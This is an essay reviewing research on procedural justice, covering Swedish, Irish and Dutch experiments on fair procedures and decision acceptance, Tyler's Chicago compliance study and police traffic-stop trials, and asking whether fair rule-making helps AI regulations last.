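# Perceived fairness in AI rule-making and how long the rules last

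## How perceived fairness could make rules last

Procedural justice is the fairness of how an authority reaches a decision and treats people in the process, as distinct from the fairness of the result. A judge can reach the right verdict after a one-sided hearing, for example. Psychologists began studying procedural justice in the 1970s with experiments on legal disputes, and later studied it in workplaces, policing and government. Governments writing rules for artificial intelligence must now decide whom to hear, when to hear them and how much to explain, but it is an open question whether these choices affect what happens to the rules. The evidence comes from experiments, older disputes over genetically modified crops and nuclear waste, regulators whom critics accused of serving industry, and the first AI laws in Europe and the United States.

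Perceived fairness is people's own judgement that a procedure was fair, whether or not it met an outside standard. If a ministry runs a careful, open consultation that hardly anyone hears about, most people will judge the process by whatever the rule's opponents tell them.

### From a fair procedure to a lasting rule

The argument that fairness makes rules last has four steps:

1. When an authority follows a fair procedure, people judge it to be fair.
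2. That judgement builds legitimacy, the belief that the authority has the right to decide and that people ought to obey it.
3. People who hold this belief accept decisions they opposed, and they do what the rules require.
4. Rules that people accept and obey are cheaper to enforce and less rewarding to attack, so they stay alive politically.

Step 3 involves both acceptance and compliance. Acceptance is willingness to go along with a decision, even one the person opposed. Compliance is doing what the rule requires, whether as a citizen or a company. A firm can comply with a law without accepting it, for example by following it to the letter while paying lobbyists to get it repealed.

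*Conceptualizing Legitimacy, Measuring Legitimating Beliefs* (Levi, Sacks and Tyler, 2009) models obedience as the result of a sense of obligation to obey. In the model, that obligation comes from procedural justice and from the trustworthiness of government, which depends on its leaders' motives, its officials' competence and the services it delivers. Levi, Sacks and Tyler tested the model on the 2005 Afrobarometer, a survey of 23,151 people in 18 African countries, and found that people who saw their government as fair and trustworthy were more willing to defer to the police, the courts and the tax department. The survey measured willingness to defer, not whether people actually obeyed. A survey taken once also can't show whether fairness produced the deference or whether people already inclined to defer also think well of their government.

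Step 4 rests mostly on argument. Levi and colleagues point out that a government without legitimacy has to spend more on watching people and punishing them. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, applies this idea to AI and argues that durable policy depends on whether the public recognises the rule-maker's authority as rightful, as well as on how well the systems perform. Abiri's main example is social media, where platforms let far more people publish but still faced a revolt over who had given them the right to set the terms. The case is suggestive, but Abiri does not measure how long any policy lasted.

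Researchers have often skipped step 1, which looks like the easy one. *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 500 journal articles on procedural fairness and found only 52 that varied the procedure itself in an experiment. Three of those 52 looked at whether people accepted the decision. The rest of the 500 started from people's impressions of fairness, so they did not test whether an authority can produce those impressions on purpose.

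Effects shrink as they pass along a chain. Suppose every variable runs from 0 to 1, a better procedure raises perceived fairness by 0.3, and moving perceived fairness from 0 to 1 raises acceptance by 0.4. The better procedure then raises acceptance by 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.12. Each further link, to compliance and then to survival in parliament, shrinks the effect again. Two sizeable correlations can therefore produce a small combined effect, which is one reason why Esaiasson and colleagues concluded that liking the result counts for more than the procedure does.

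They also note that most of the research is about what they call implementation decisions, in which an official deals with one person, for instance by refusing a building permit. An AI law is a policy decision, which affects millions of people, almost none of whom will ever meet the person who wrote it.

### What people count as fair

Bobocel and Gosse, in *Procedural Justice* (2015), trace the field to three bodies of work, including that of John Thibaut, a social psychologist, and Laurens Walker, a law professor. Thibaut and Walker ran simulated legal disputes in the early 1970s and summarized them in a 1975 book. They distinguished control over the process (who presents the evidence) from control over the decision (who gives the verdict). People who could present their own case rated the procedure as fairer, even when a third party had full control over the decision. Later researchers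 used the term "voice" for the chance to state one's view to the decision-maker before the decision.

In 1980 Gerald Leventhal, a psychologist who studied how groups divide up resources, proposed six rules for fair procedures. Under these rules, a fair procedure is consistent across people and over time, keeps out self-interest and prejudice, uses accurate information, allows mistakes to be corrected, reflects the concerns of everyone affected, and fits prevailing ethical standards. Leventhal was speculating, and the rules were tested only later.

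Allan Lind and Tom Tyler's 1988 book *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* argued that people care about procedures partly because they learn from them where they stand in a group. An official who listens politely, for example, signals that people count as members. This added to the older view that people want a say because it helps them get what they want. This and later work led to an emphasis on how authorities treat people, which Tyler, in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, places alongside the quality of decision-making.

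Five elements recur in this literature. The right-hand column gives the form each might take when a government writes rules.

| Element | Meaning | Main origin | In rule-making |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | People can state their view before the decision | Thibaut and Walker; Leventhal | An agency asks for comments while it can still change the draft |
| Neutrality | The authority applies the same standards to everyone and keeps its own interests out | Leventhal; Tyler | Officials publish their meetings with companies |
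| Respect | The authority is polite and takes people's rights seriously | Lind and Tyler | Officials answer objections from people who are not experts |
| Trustworthy motives | People believe that the authority is trying to do right by them | Lind and Tyler | Ministers give their real reasons, including the awkward ones |
| Correctability | Someone can get a wrong decision changed | Leventhal | The law provides for appeals and a review |

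In *What Is Procedural Justice?* (1988), Tyler examined which criteria ordinary people use to judge fairness. Interviewers telephoned 1,575 Chicago residents in 1984, and Tyler analysed the 652 who had dealt with the police or the courts in the past year. Seven criteria separately affected whether they thought the authorities had acted fairly: effort to be fair, honesty, ethical conduct, the chance to make their case, the quality of the decision, the chance to correct errors, and freedom from bias. Consistency, which four earlier studies had ranked first, was not among them. The weight of each criterion varied with the situation but hardly at all with the kind of person, so a list based on dealings with the police and courts may not apply unchanged to the drafting of a statute. A smaller finding relevant to regulators is that only a third of the respondents knew of any body they could have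 complained to.

If people want a say only to influence the outcome, consultations should lose their effect once people see that their comments never change anything. If people also value being heard for its own sake, a courteous hearing could lead even those who lose to accept the decision. Lind and Tyler thought that both motives operate together. They also predicted that fair procedures would have the most effect on people's long-term loyalty to an institution, while the fairness of the result would have the most effect on their reaction to any single decision. If this applies to AI, an open process would improve the regulator's standing more than the popularity of a particular law.

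### What counts as lasting

A regime is a set of rules together with the bodies that write, apply and enforce them. It is durable if it takes effect and is still working, in recognisable form, after its opponents have had a fair chance at it. Four signs are open to observation:

- the rules take effect on the dates that the law set;
- the responsible body enforces them, with inspections, orders or fines;
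- they survive a change of government, or a change in who controls the legislature;
- the main duties are still there after any amendments.

Researchers have not agreed on how long a rule must last to count as durable. Jordan and Moore (2020), in *The Quest for Durability*, a study of climate policy in the European Union, report that scholars often use one electoral cycle. They separate a policy's instruments from its goals and its outcomes, and accept that instruments may need adjusting for the policy to reach its goals. An amendment that clarifies a definition is therefore not a sign of weakness, but one that exempts most of the companies the law was meant for is a serious loss, even if the law keeps its name. Many amendments fall between these two, and classifying them takes judgement.

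New rules often fail, so a failure needs no unusual explanation. *After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) found that US federal programmes are commonly restructured or ended, and proposed that a programme is most at risk when the party make-up of Congress differs a good deal from that of the Congress that passed it. The University of Chicago's *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation* gives figures from this line of research, which covered all 2,059 federal programmes that Congress set up between 1971 and 2003. In each of its first ten years, a programme had a 4 to 5 per cent chance of being altered or ended, and a 1 per cent chance of being ended. Compounded over the decade, the chance of being altered or ended is between a third and two-fifths. The risk then falls, partly because interest groups and officials have had time to rally round the programme, but every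 AI law now in force is less than ten years old. Many of the federal programmes studied hand out money, so the figures are only a rough guide to laws that impose duties on companies.

A rule can last a long time without being good. Jordan and Moore note that long-lived farm and transport policies have been among the main obstacles to cutting emissions. Levi and colleagues similarly point out that legitimacy means people go along with the exercise of power, and that governments have often won support for bad laws. Bad rules can also last because of regulatory capture, the steering of a regulator towards the interests of the industry it regulates and away from the public interest. A captured regime may last for decades because the companies it regulates are content with it. Perceived capture is the public belief that a regulator is captured, whether or not it is, and it can damage an honest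 regulator as well as a corrupt one.

### Whose sense of fairness matters

Most of the psychological research concerns members of the public. They can vote, protest, boycott a product or refuse to cooperate, but few of them follow a technical law closely. Eric Patashnik, a political scientist at Brown University, told the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, that polls taken when a law passes are a poor guide to whether it will last, because people often have no settled opinion until they feel its effects. He made an exception for prominent issues. Under the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health reform, people liked the ban on charging more for existing illnesses, which survived, and disliked the requirement to buy insurance, which Congress later made unenforceable.

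Regulated firms track every clause, and they can comply, delay, sue, lobby or move their business. They also deal with the regulator repeatedly, so fair treatment might matter to them. But the theory barely covers whether a company's lawyers and engineers react to fair treatment as a Chicago motorist does. A firm that feels badly treated may also just dislike the cost. Jordan and Moore explain that this is a standing problem for regulation because rules of this type concentrate costs on a few organisations and spread the benefits thinly over everyone else, so opponents have stronger reasons to organise than supporters have.

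Legislators and organised groups decide whether to reopen a law. In *Reforms at Risk*, Patashnik argues that lasting reforms break up the old interests around a policy and rearrange its politics. In an interview, he rated the mobilisation of interest groups as the most important factor in the long run. He also described research finding that a law passed by one party alone is more likely to face repeal than one with votes from both, whatever the size of the majority. A party that had no part in writing a law may well regard the process as unfair, but it probably also objects to the content, and we can't separate the two objections using the voting record.

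Public anger over how a law was made can change the law only if someone with the power to amend it acts on that anger. An industry can lobby the same legislators even when the public is not angry.

### Four other explanations

Any account of why a rule survived or fell through the fairness of its making has to get past four rivals.

People who get the result they want tend to call the procedure fair as well, so survey answers about fairness may partly reflect outcome favourability. This is how closely a decision matches what a person wanted beforehand, for whatever reason. It is broader than self-interest. Esaiasson and colleagues give the example of someone who opposes a congestion tax because it would hit poor drivers hardest. Complaints about the process are stronger evidence that the process itself seemed unfair if people made them before they knew the result, or if some of the winners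 made them too.

If a rule changed because a powerful group wanted it to, the timing should follow shifts in the group's interests or access to policymakers, whatever the public thinks of the procedure. But such a group rarely cites its own profits. It has good reason to say that it wasn't consulted, so a complaint about process may really be an objection to cost.

A rule that few people have noticed can last for years with little or no legitimacy, because nobody has a reason to attack it. How long it lasts becomes evidence about its legitimacy only after a scandal, a price rise or an election has drawn attention to it.

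The rule may have been unworkable. If the technical standards are late, the definitions cover the wrong products or the agency has no staff, even the rule's supporters may want a delay. Useful evidence here includes what the officials who had to apply the rule said at the time, and whether other rules made by a similar process lasted.

More than one of these can be true of the same law.

### How the experiments work

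Experiments can change one factor at a time, which rarely happens in history. In a vignette experiment, people read randomly varied versions of a short scenario and then judge it. Esaiasson and colleagues asked people in Sweden to imagine that their municipality was about to decide whether to ban religious symbols in schools, and first recorded whether each person favoured a ban. Each participant then read that local politicians, expert administrators or citizens voting in a referendum had made the decision, and whether the ban had gone through. Participants rated how fair the process was and how willing they were to accept the decision. Because chance alone determined who read which version, any difference in average acceptance between the groups must come from the wording, apart from random error. Recording people's preferences beforehand also let the researchers separate the effect of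 getting the outcome they wanted from the effect of the procedure.

A conjoint experiment varies many features at once. Each person chooses between two proposals, perhaps two ways of regulating AI, described by features such as who writes the rules, who sits on the committee and how large the fines are. A computer sets every feature at random, and the person repeats the choice several times with new pairs. Suppose people choose proposals with an independent regulator 56 per cent of the time and proposals with an industry body 44 per cent of the time. The gap of 12 percentage points is the effect of having an independent regulator rather than an industry body, averaged over the other features.

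Both methods record what people say about an imagined decision, usually within minutes of reading about it, so they provide evidence on the first three steps of the argument but hardly any on the fourth. The conjoint design also forces a choice between two proposals, and a person may pick the better of two laws while being unwilling to accept either.

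## Swedish experiments on fair procedures and acceptance

Esaiasson and colleagues ran 27 experiments in Sweden, including the vignette about religious symbols in schools, and then checked their conclusions on a national sample. They wanted to trace each step from the procedure an authority uses to people's willingness to accept its decision.

### The 27 experiments

Eighteen of the experiments were vignettes about religious symbols, teachers' right to take noisy phones from pupils, or how to spend a sum of money. The other nine were field experiments with real decisions. The researchers gave high school classes an average of $290 each, to donate to the medical charity Doctors Without Borders or spend on a class celebration. Students discussed the choice for about twenty minutes and stated their preferences. A vote, a group of representatives or an expert then settled the matter, depending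 on the procedure randomly assigned to that class.

Fifteen experiments compared a direct vote with a decision by expert officials or elected representatives. The remaining twelve compared two versions of the same procedure. In one of these, an expert decided either with or without a prior discussion among the students. In another, the experimenters made some classes vote again to help the losing option. Others varied whether the ballot was secret, whether the public debate was calm or spiteful, and whether the representatives were chosen by election or lottery.

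Participants rated fairness and their willingness to accept and comply on seven-point scales. Esaiasson and colleagues converted every variable to run from 0 to 1, so an effect of 0.1 is a tenth of the scale. Most participants were high school students, and the rest were teachers, political science students and travellers at Gothenburg's central station. The 27 comparisons come from 12 rounds of data collection, and some reuse the same participants, so they are not all independent.

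### The model, path by path

The model has four main paths:

- Path A runs from the procedure to perceived fairness. It is strong if people notice a better procedure and judge it to be fairer.
- Path B runs from perceived fairness to acceptance.
- Path C runs from outcome favourability to perceived fairness. People who dislike a decision may mark down the process that produced it.
- Path D runs from outcome favourability straight to acceptance.

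Esaiasson and colleagues added a fifth path, E, straight from the procedure to acceptance, in case procedures also work through something other than perceived fairness. They estimated all five with two equations:

perceived fairness = A × procedure + C × outcome + a constant

acceptance = B × perceived fairness + D × outcome + E × procedure + a constant

In the comparison of a referendum with expert officials, "procedure" is 1 for people who read about a referendum and 0 for the rest. "Outcome" is 1 for people who got the decision they wanted and 0 for the rest. Substituting the first equation into the second gives a total effect of A × B + E for the procedure and C × B + D for the outcome.

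In the first experiment, 312 station travellers read that either a local referendum or school officials had decided whether to ban religious symbols. The referendum raised perceived fairness by 0.285 of the length of the fairness scale (path A). Moving from the bottom of that scale to the top was associated with a rise of 0.378 in acceptance (path B), so the gain in acceptance through fairness was 0.285 × 0.378, or 0.108. Path E reduced this by 0.011, leaving a total effect of 0.097, a little over half a step on the seven-point scale.

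Getting the preferred outcome raised perceived fairness by 0.196 and directly raised acceptance by 0.323. Its total effect on acceptance was therefore 0.196 × 0.378 + 0.323, or 0.397, which is nearly two and a half steps. Even a procedure that moved everyone from "completely unfair" to "completely fair" would raise acceptance by 0.378, slightly less than getting the preferred outcome does.

| Path | Station travellers: referendum or officials | National sample: referendum or council | Experiments out of 27 with a significant effect |
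|---|---|---|---|
| A: procedure to perceived fairness | 0.285 | 0.123 | 19 |
| B: perceived fairness to acceptance | 0.378 | 0.467 | 27 |
| C: outcome to perceived fairness | 0.196 | 0.258 | 25 |
| D: outcome to acceptance | 0.323 | 0.295 | 26 |
| E: procedure to acceptance | −0.011 | −0.034 | 4 (two positive, two negative) |
| Total effect of procedure | 0.097 | 0.024 | 7 |
| Total effect of outcome | 0.397 | 0.416 | 27 |

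The simple average of Esaiasson and colleagues' 27 totals is 0.04 for procedure and 0.33 for outcome. They describe the outcome effect as about twice as strong as the procedure effect, but that ratio fits only a few of the experiments in which procedure did best. In the nine field experiments, where real money was at stake, both averages were roughly half as large as in the vignettes.

Most of the procedure effects above come from replacing officials or politicians with a direct vote, which few governments can do often. The choice between experts and elected representatives rarely made any difference to acceptance. That comparison is more relevant to a government deciding whether an agency or a parliament should write its AI rules.

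In a few experiments, the direct path (path E) cancelled the gain from fairness. For example, in one pair of field conditions, students rated a class vote 0.273 fairer than an expert's decision, which should have raised acceptance by 0.087. But the direct path was −0.126, so the total was −0.040, too close to zero to count as an effect. Perhaps losing to classmates is harder to accept than losing to an outsider, but the model cannot show this.

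Esaiasson and colleagues asked a national sample of 1,001 Swedish adults, from a randomly recruited panel, about a local ban on begging, a real political dispute at the time. This addressed the objection that the evidence came mainly from teenagers and invented controversies. Respondents saw a referendum as fairer than a council decision, but its total effect on acceptance, 0.024, was not distinguishable from zero. The effect fell to 0.004 when the researchers used different questions to measure fairness and acceptance.

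### What the result leaves standing

Procedure changed perceived fairness in 19 of the 27 experiments, although the coefficient was negative in one of those 19. Perceived fairness was positively associated with acceptance in all 27. The experiments therefore do not show that people are indifferent to procedure.

Path B is the weakest part of the model, because researchers cannot randomly assign perceived fairness. Participants answered the questions on fairness and acceptance close together, and some may have expressed the same general feeling about the decision in both answers. Esaiasson and colleagues accept that the two concepts may overlap and that each could influence the other. If so, the figure for B is too high. The total effects do not have this problem, because the researchers randomised the procedure and, in most of the experiments, the decision too.

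One of the largest procedure effects, 0.135, came from the classes whose second vote the experimenters had forced. An openly rigged process may therefore reduce acceptance of an authority's decisions more than extra fairness increases it. This is only one experiment with 210 students, but experiments on consultations dominated by business tested a similar idea.

Esaiasson and colleagues conclude that a decent democratic government can do little to increase acceptance of a controversial decision by improving its procedures. The coefficients support this, but they compare the effects of procedures and outcomes, which a government cannot use in the same way. It can improve a procedure for everyone, but reversing a decision only swaps the winners and losers.

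If 60 per cent of people favour a ban and 40 per cent oppose it, the station travellers' figures imply that choosing the popular option over the unpopular one raises average acceptance by 0.397 × (0.6 − 0.4), or about 0.08. This is slightly less than the 0.097 gained by holding a referendum. With a 70 to 30 split, choosing the popular option gains 0.16, clearly more than the referendum does. In the national sample, the referendum added so little that the outcome matters more even with a 53 to 47 split. The evidence that outcomes affect acceptance more than procedures do is therefore strong, but on evenly divided questions it is weaker than comparing the coefficients directly suggests.

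### Influence, listening and explaining

Arnesen (2017), in *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability*, reached a similar result with two survey experiments on the general population. The experiments independently varied whether people could influence a decision and whether it went their way. People who got the decision they wanted found it much more acceptable, while influence generally made no difference. Arnesen reads this as support for "stealth democracy", the view that citizens prefer to have as little as possible to do with political decisions.

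Besides giving people influence over a decision, an authority can listen to them and explain itself. Esaiasson, Gilljam and Persson (2016), in *Responsiveness Beyond Policy Satisfaction*, asked 975 Swedes to imagine that politicians were about to make it easier for foreigners to settle in the country. Some read that the politicians had decided without much public debate, while others read that there had been a wide debate and that the politicians said they had followed it closely. A third group also read that the politicians had explained their reasoning. The politicians then either went ahead with the plan or dropped it.

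Listening raised people's willingness to comply by 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and listening and explaining together raised it by 1.0. Getting the preferred decision raised it by 3.1. Trust in the politicians followed much the same pattern. Following majority opinion had no effect by itself. It seemed to have one until the researchers controlled for each person's own preference, which suggests that people liked majority decisions mostly because they agreed with them.

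Procedure's effect was a third as large as the outcome's, a much higher ratio than in the other Swedish experiments, and the design helps to explain why. The politicians who did not listen had decided with hardly any public debate, so listening was compared with a poor process. The vignettes also told participants plainly that politicians had listened. Even so, participants who got the decision they wanted rated the politicians 1.2 points more responsive than participants who read the same account of the process but did not.

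The researchers then studied a real dispute, where nobody gives people a clear description of what the politicians did. Late in 2010 an affluent Swedish suburb proposed a school reorganisation that would move nearly 700 children. After months of protest the council adopted a compromise that spared about half of the protesters' schools. The researchers surveyed 214 protesting parents in January 2011, before the decision, and again in March.

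Before the decision, 95 per cent of the parents had a negative view of the plan. Afterwards 47 per cent were satisfied and 53 per cent were not, close to the even split expected if parents cared mainly about their own child's school. All of them had been through the same process, but the satisfied parents rated the politicians about 1.7 points more responsive on a 0-to-10 scale, after allowing for their earlier ratings. They also became more satisfied with local democracy, while the dissatisfied parents' view of it hardly changed. The survey did not record which children had to move, and it measured satisfaction and responsiveness at the same time, so the direction of influence is uncertain. But the pattern matches path C, in which people judge the process partly by what they got from it.

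### Taking part, or hearing that others did

Few citizens will ever comment on a draft AI law, so a consultation's effect on people who only hear about it may matter more than its effect on those who take part. Hirschl and Hudson (2024), in *A Fair Process Matters*, separated these effects with two experiments on the writing of an imaginary constitution. Together, the experiments covered Australia, Britain, Canada, Ireland, Switzerland and the United States.

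In the first experiment, people read five draft articles of a constitution, on subjects such as the right to life and term limits. Some voted on how each article should change. In the second round, these voters saw revisions that matched all their votes, went against all of them, or were a random mixture. Among the 1,150 people who completed both rounds, voting did not raise support for the constitution, whether or not the revisions they saw matched their votes. The group that saw the mixture was, if anything, slightly more negative than the control group. Describing a fair process to people did not raise support either.

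In the second experiment, people read a complete constitution, a version of Iceland's 2011 draft with the national references removed, and saw a lightly revised version three weeks later. One group commented on the draft. Another read that tens of thousands of citizens had sent comments, which staff had summarised and the drafters had carefully considered. Nobody told this group that the comments had changed the text.

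Commenting had no effect overall, but it lowered support among the Americans. The description of a careful process raised support by 0.56 points on a scale from 1 to 10. Hirschl and Hudson conclude that the appearance of a fair process is what links participation with support.

The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The figure of 0.56 comes from the 467 people who spent at least ten minutes on the second round, out of 1,299 who completed it. The fairness group had more to read, so the ten-minute rule may have kept different kinds of people in different groups and undermined the randomisation. In the full samples for each country, the effect was modest in Britain and statistically indistinguishable from zero in the other three. Another group that both commented and read the description showed only a small gain, which could be due to chance. If the appearance of fairness does increase support,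 a government could gain support by describing its process well while ignoring what people say, which should worry anyone designing a consultation.

### The people who lose

Winners seldom need persuading to accept a decision, so the practical value of fair procedures depends on how they affect losers. Esaiasson and colleagues found no sign that procedure mattered more to losers than to winners. But Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022), in *Scaling Up*, cite several studies in which people valued having a voice most when they lost, and they designed their own experiment so that every participant lost.

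Researchers asked 1,309 people in Ireland whether the country should introduce a universal basic income, a regular payment of €200 a week to every adult. All of them then read that the decision had gone against them. Half read that parliament had made the decision, and the other half that voters had made it in a referendum. Some also read about a citizens' assembly, a group of ordinary people chosen at random to hear experts, discuss an issue and give advice. Ireland suited the experiment because it has held several such assemblies, including one on abortion, and most voters had heard of them.

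A referendum raised perceived fairness by 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and acceptance of the unwelcome decision by 1.1 points. A citizens' assembly whose advice the decision followed raised acceptance by 0.6 points compared with having no assembly, even though the assembly had also recommended against what these participants wanted. When parliament or the voters overruled an assembly that had agreed with the participant, acceptance was no higher or lower than without an assembly.

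How often governments follow such advice therefore matters. Germann and colleagues report that the French government rejected 53 per cent of the recommendations from its citizens' convention on climate and modified another 37 per cent.

The Irish referendum effect, 1.1 points out of 10, equals about 0.11 on the Swedish scale, several times the 0.024 from the Swedish national sample. The Irish benefit came mainly from people with low trust in politicians, which could account for part of the difference if Swedes trust their politicians more. The measures also differed, since the Swedish one covered willingness to comply as well as acceptance. Because every Irish participant lost, the experiment cannot show whether winners would have reacted the same way.

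Werner and Marien (2020) pooled twelve experiments from the Netherlands and Sweden, with 5,352 participants in total, in *Process vs. Outcome*. In all twelve, people thought a participatory process was fairer than a decision by representatives, even when they disliked the outcome. In one Dutch vignette, reproduced in the paper's appendix, a municipality had to decide whether to open a centre for 150 Syrian refugees.

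Werner and Marien argue that a fair process should be judged by whether losers feel better treated than they would under the usual arrangements. Researchers often ask instead whether it can close the gap between winners and losers, and are disappointed when it does not. Werner and Marien make a good point, but their finding is about perceived fairness, which is path A. Esaiasson and colleagues also found that direct votes usually seem fairer, but the two groups disagree about how much this increases acceptance.

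Averages may also hide differences in which procedures people want. In *Does Multilevel Government Increase Legitimacy* (2025), 1,855 Norwegians said whether they would accept a decision to close a school or college in their municipality. People who favoured decentralisation were more willing to accept a decision by a local or regional government, and more supportive of national decisions that had involved those governments. The same procedure could therefore please half of a population and annoy the other half, and an experiment that reported only the average would show almost no effect.

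### From one decision to many years

Nobody seems to have repeated the whole Swedish set of experiments in another country. *The relationship between political procedural justice and attitudes toward the political system* (Gulevich, Borovikova and Rodionova, 2023) is a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many studies, but it concerns attitudes to the political system as a whole rather than acceptance of particular decisions. Remcho's *Determinants of Citizens’ Acceptance of Salient Policy Decisions* describes a more relevant review, which draws on more than 20,000 articles in political science, economics and public health. Remcho sets out to estimate the effects of personal characteristics, the personal relevance of the decision, and political polarisation, but not the effect of procedure.

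More experiments like these would still leave a gap, because almost all of them measure the reaction to one decision. The longest follow-ups here were about two months in the Swedish suburb and three weeks in the constitution experiment.

Fair procedures could matter more over a longer period than these experiments suggest. If a person wins about half of the decisions that affect them, the effects of winning and losing on their opinion of the authority may largely cancel. If the authority always decides fairly, each decision should improve that opinion a little, and these gains might build up into the long-term loyalty that Lind and Tyler predicted. Esaiasson and colleagues leave this possibility open, but none of these experiments measured whether the gains add up or fade between decisions.

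The cancelling also depends on different sides losing at different times. In *The Effect of Losing Repeatedly on Loser's Consent*, Kern, Muradova and Marien ask whether a voice in the process can still reconcile people to the outcome when their side loses again and again. A company that objects to a regulation is in a similar position, since a single law can impose costs on it every year. Researchers have studied behaviour to answer a separate question, whether fair treatment makes people or companies more likely to obey.

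Experiments also start with people who have an opinion. In the Irish study, 92 participants at first had no view on a basic income. The researchers asked them again and dropped the 26 who still had none. On a technical rule about AI, the undecided may be the majority, and they would hardly have a preferred outcome. Procedure might then matter more to them, or they might pay no attention to either procedure or outcome. The outcome would start to affect their acceptance only when they felt the rule's effects, long after the consultation had closed.

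The historical examples are mixed. Hirschl and Hudson point out that Japan's 1946 constitution and Germany's 1949 Basic Law had no public participation and a good deal of foreign drafting, yet both now have wide support. South Africa consulted its public extensively between 1994 and 1996, and its constitution has kept its support through severe political crises, including the forced resignations of two presidents. Thailand's 2007 constitution, which they say lacked meaningful participation, did not last long. These countries differ in so many other ways, from economic growth to the power of their armies, that comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the drafting process. Hirschl and Hudson suggest that measuring this effect properly would require following the same people for decades, as some medical studies do, while holding other influences constant, and they doubt that this is feasible.

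## Fair treatment and compliance with the law

The acceptance experiments recorded what people said they would put up with, but compliance depends on what they do later, often when nobody is watching. Tom Tyler's 1990 book *Why People Obey the Law* argued that fair treatment by the authorities makes people more likely to obey, and much of the later research extends or disputes the book.

### Tyler's Chicago study

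The book draws on the same Chicago interviews from which Tyler derived the seven criteria of fairness. Interviewers questioned 1,575 residents in 1984 and a random 804 of them again a year later. This design, known as a panel, lets a researcher compare someone's views before and after an encounter with the police.

Tyler asked about six everyday offences: disturbing the neighbours with noise, littering, drink-driving, speeding, stealing inexpensive items from shops and parking illegally. To measure legitimacy, the interviewers asked whether people felt obliged to obey the authorities regardless of personal gain, and how much they supported those authorities. They also asked how likely people thought they were to be caught, whether friends would disapprove, and whether the offences were morally wrong.

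In *Obeying the Law in America* (2001), Tyler reports that personal morality had the strongest influence on compliance, followed by legitimacy and then the perceived risk of punishment. Fairness affected compliance indirectly, because people who thought the police and courts used fair procedures were more likely to regard them as legitimate. In *Understanding Legal Compliance*, a review of Tyler's book, Hamilton (1991) explains that Tyler concentrated on legitimacy because authorities can change it more easily than people's morals.

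One of Tyler's examples comes from a Chicago traffic court, where judges routinely dismissed the cases of drivers who turned up in person. The drivers paid nothing and kept a clean record, but many were angry because they had wanted to present their evidence. Since they had won, an unwelcome result can't explain their anger. However, the example doesn't show that this anger led them to break the law later.

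Hamilton admired the panel study but thought its results were the ones that most needed replication. Only 291 people in the second round had had a serious encounter with the police or courts, and several causal models could fit the same answers. Compliance was also self-reported, which Tyler later called the book's biggest weakness. People who want to look respectable may claim both to respect the police and to obey the speed limit, which would make the two answers correlated even if neither is true.

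*What Moves Joe Driver?* (Hertogh, 2015) compared such answers with official records. The Dutch agency that collects traffic fines drew a sample of recent offenders, and 1,182 of the 7,000 people invited completed a survey. Drivers who thought the agency had treated them fairly reported more compliance, but the association was small. A rise of one standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers vary) in perceived fairness went with a rise of 0.078 standard deviations in reported compliance. The association was larger, at 0.153, for believing that the traffic laws themselves were legitimate. The perceived risk of being caught made no significant difference.

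For 461 of these drivers, Hertogh counted the tickets they had received in the previous year. Those who felt a stronger obligation to obey the law were less likely to have three to six tickets rather than one or two. Support for the police and belief in the legitimacy of the traffic laws, which had both predicted what drivers said about themselves, did not predict their tickets. Hertogh left perceived fairness out of this analysis because too many people had skipped the questions about it. The tickets came before the survey, so some drivers may have felt less obliged to obey because they had been fined.

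### The roadside trials in Queensland and Scotland

A randomised trial can avoid part of this problem, because the researcher decides who receives the fairer treatment. *Procedural justice, routine encounters and citizen perceptions of police* (Mazerolle, Bennett and colleagues, 2012) reports the first such trial with police on the road. Police in Queensland stop drivers at random for breath tests, and the researchers randomly assigned 60 of these operations to the usual procedure or to a new script. The usual stop took half a minute or less and involved little beyond the test. Under the script, officers greeted drivers, explained the operation, invited questions, thanked them for something such as wearing a seatbelt, and gave them a newsletter.

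Drivers who met the scripted officers were 1.24 times as likely to report that their views on drinking and driving had changed. They were also more satisfied with the police, by 0.18 standard deviations, and reported complying more during the stop, by 0.07 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.07 means that a driver picked at random from the scripted stops would report more compliance than one from the ordinary stops about 52 times in 100, compared with 50 if the script had no effect. The trial did not measure whether drivers drove drunk less often.

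In *Enhancing public trust and police legitimacy during road traffic encounters*, MacQueen and Bradford (2015) tried to repeat the result during a Scottish road safety campaign over Christmas 2013. Scottish police cannot carry out random breath tests, and the officers thought a script would be too rigid, so they received a checklist of key messages and a leaflet for drivers instead. The researchers paired similar road policing units and randomly chose one unit from each pair to use the new materials. They surveyed drivers before and after the change and compared the trends in the two groups.

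| | Queensland | Scotland |
|---|---|---|
| Usual stop | Very short, with little explanation | Longer and more varied, and many officers already explained and reassured |
| Addition | A script and a newsletter | Key messages and a leaflet |
| Groups randomised | 60 breath-testing operations | 20 road policing units |
| Survey response | 13 per cent | 6.6 per cent (816 of 12,431) |
| Satisfaction with the stop | Rose by 0.18 standard deviations | Fell relative to the comparison units |
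| Compliance | Self-reported, up by 0.07 standard deviations | Not among the seven outcomes |

In Scotland, drivers' views of the stops improved in the comparison units but not in the units with the new materials. Perceived fairness and satisfaction fell relative to the comparison units, though the effects were significant only at the 10 per cent level. General trust in the police and police legitimacy did not change significantly. All seven estimates were negative, but they came from the same drivers, so they are not independent evidence. Two of the comparison units produced 39 per cent of the replies, and an improvement there could account for much of the gap.

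The most likely reason for the difference is that Scottish officers were already doing much of what the intervention required. At least 80 per cent of drivers answered each question about the stop positively, which left little room to improve. MacQueen and Bradford suggest that the extra messages may have made stops longer or officers sound scripted, but they had no measure of how long the stops took. The leaflet alone is unlikely to be the cause, since the 20 drivers who couldn't remember receiving one were even more negative.

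Similarly, the large effect in the Swedish experiment on listening politicians came from a comparison with politicians who had allowed hardly any debate. A rule-maker who has been ignoring everyone may gain a good deal by starting to listen, but one who already holds open hearings and answers comments may gain nothing from more explanatory material and could annoy the people who have to read it.

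### Does fairness cause compliance?

Nagin and Telep argue in *Procedural justice and legal compliance* that research has not yet shown that fairness causes compliance. They first made this argument in a 2017 essay, and when they reviewed the studies published since then, they still found only associations.

Causation could easily run the other way, because people who often break the law are more likely to meet the police as suspects and so have more reason to think badly of them. Tyler largely agreed that experiments in policing were scarce, but argued that experiments in other settings were strong enough to justify reforms.

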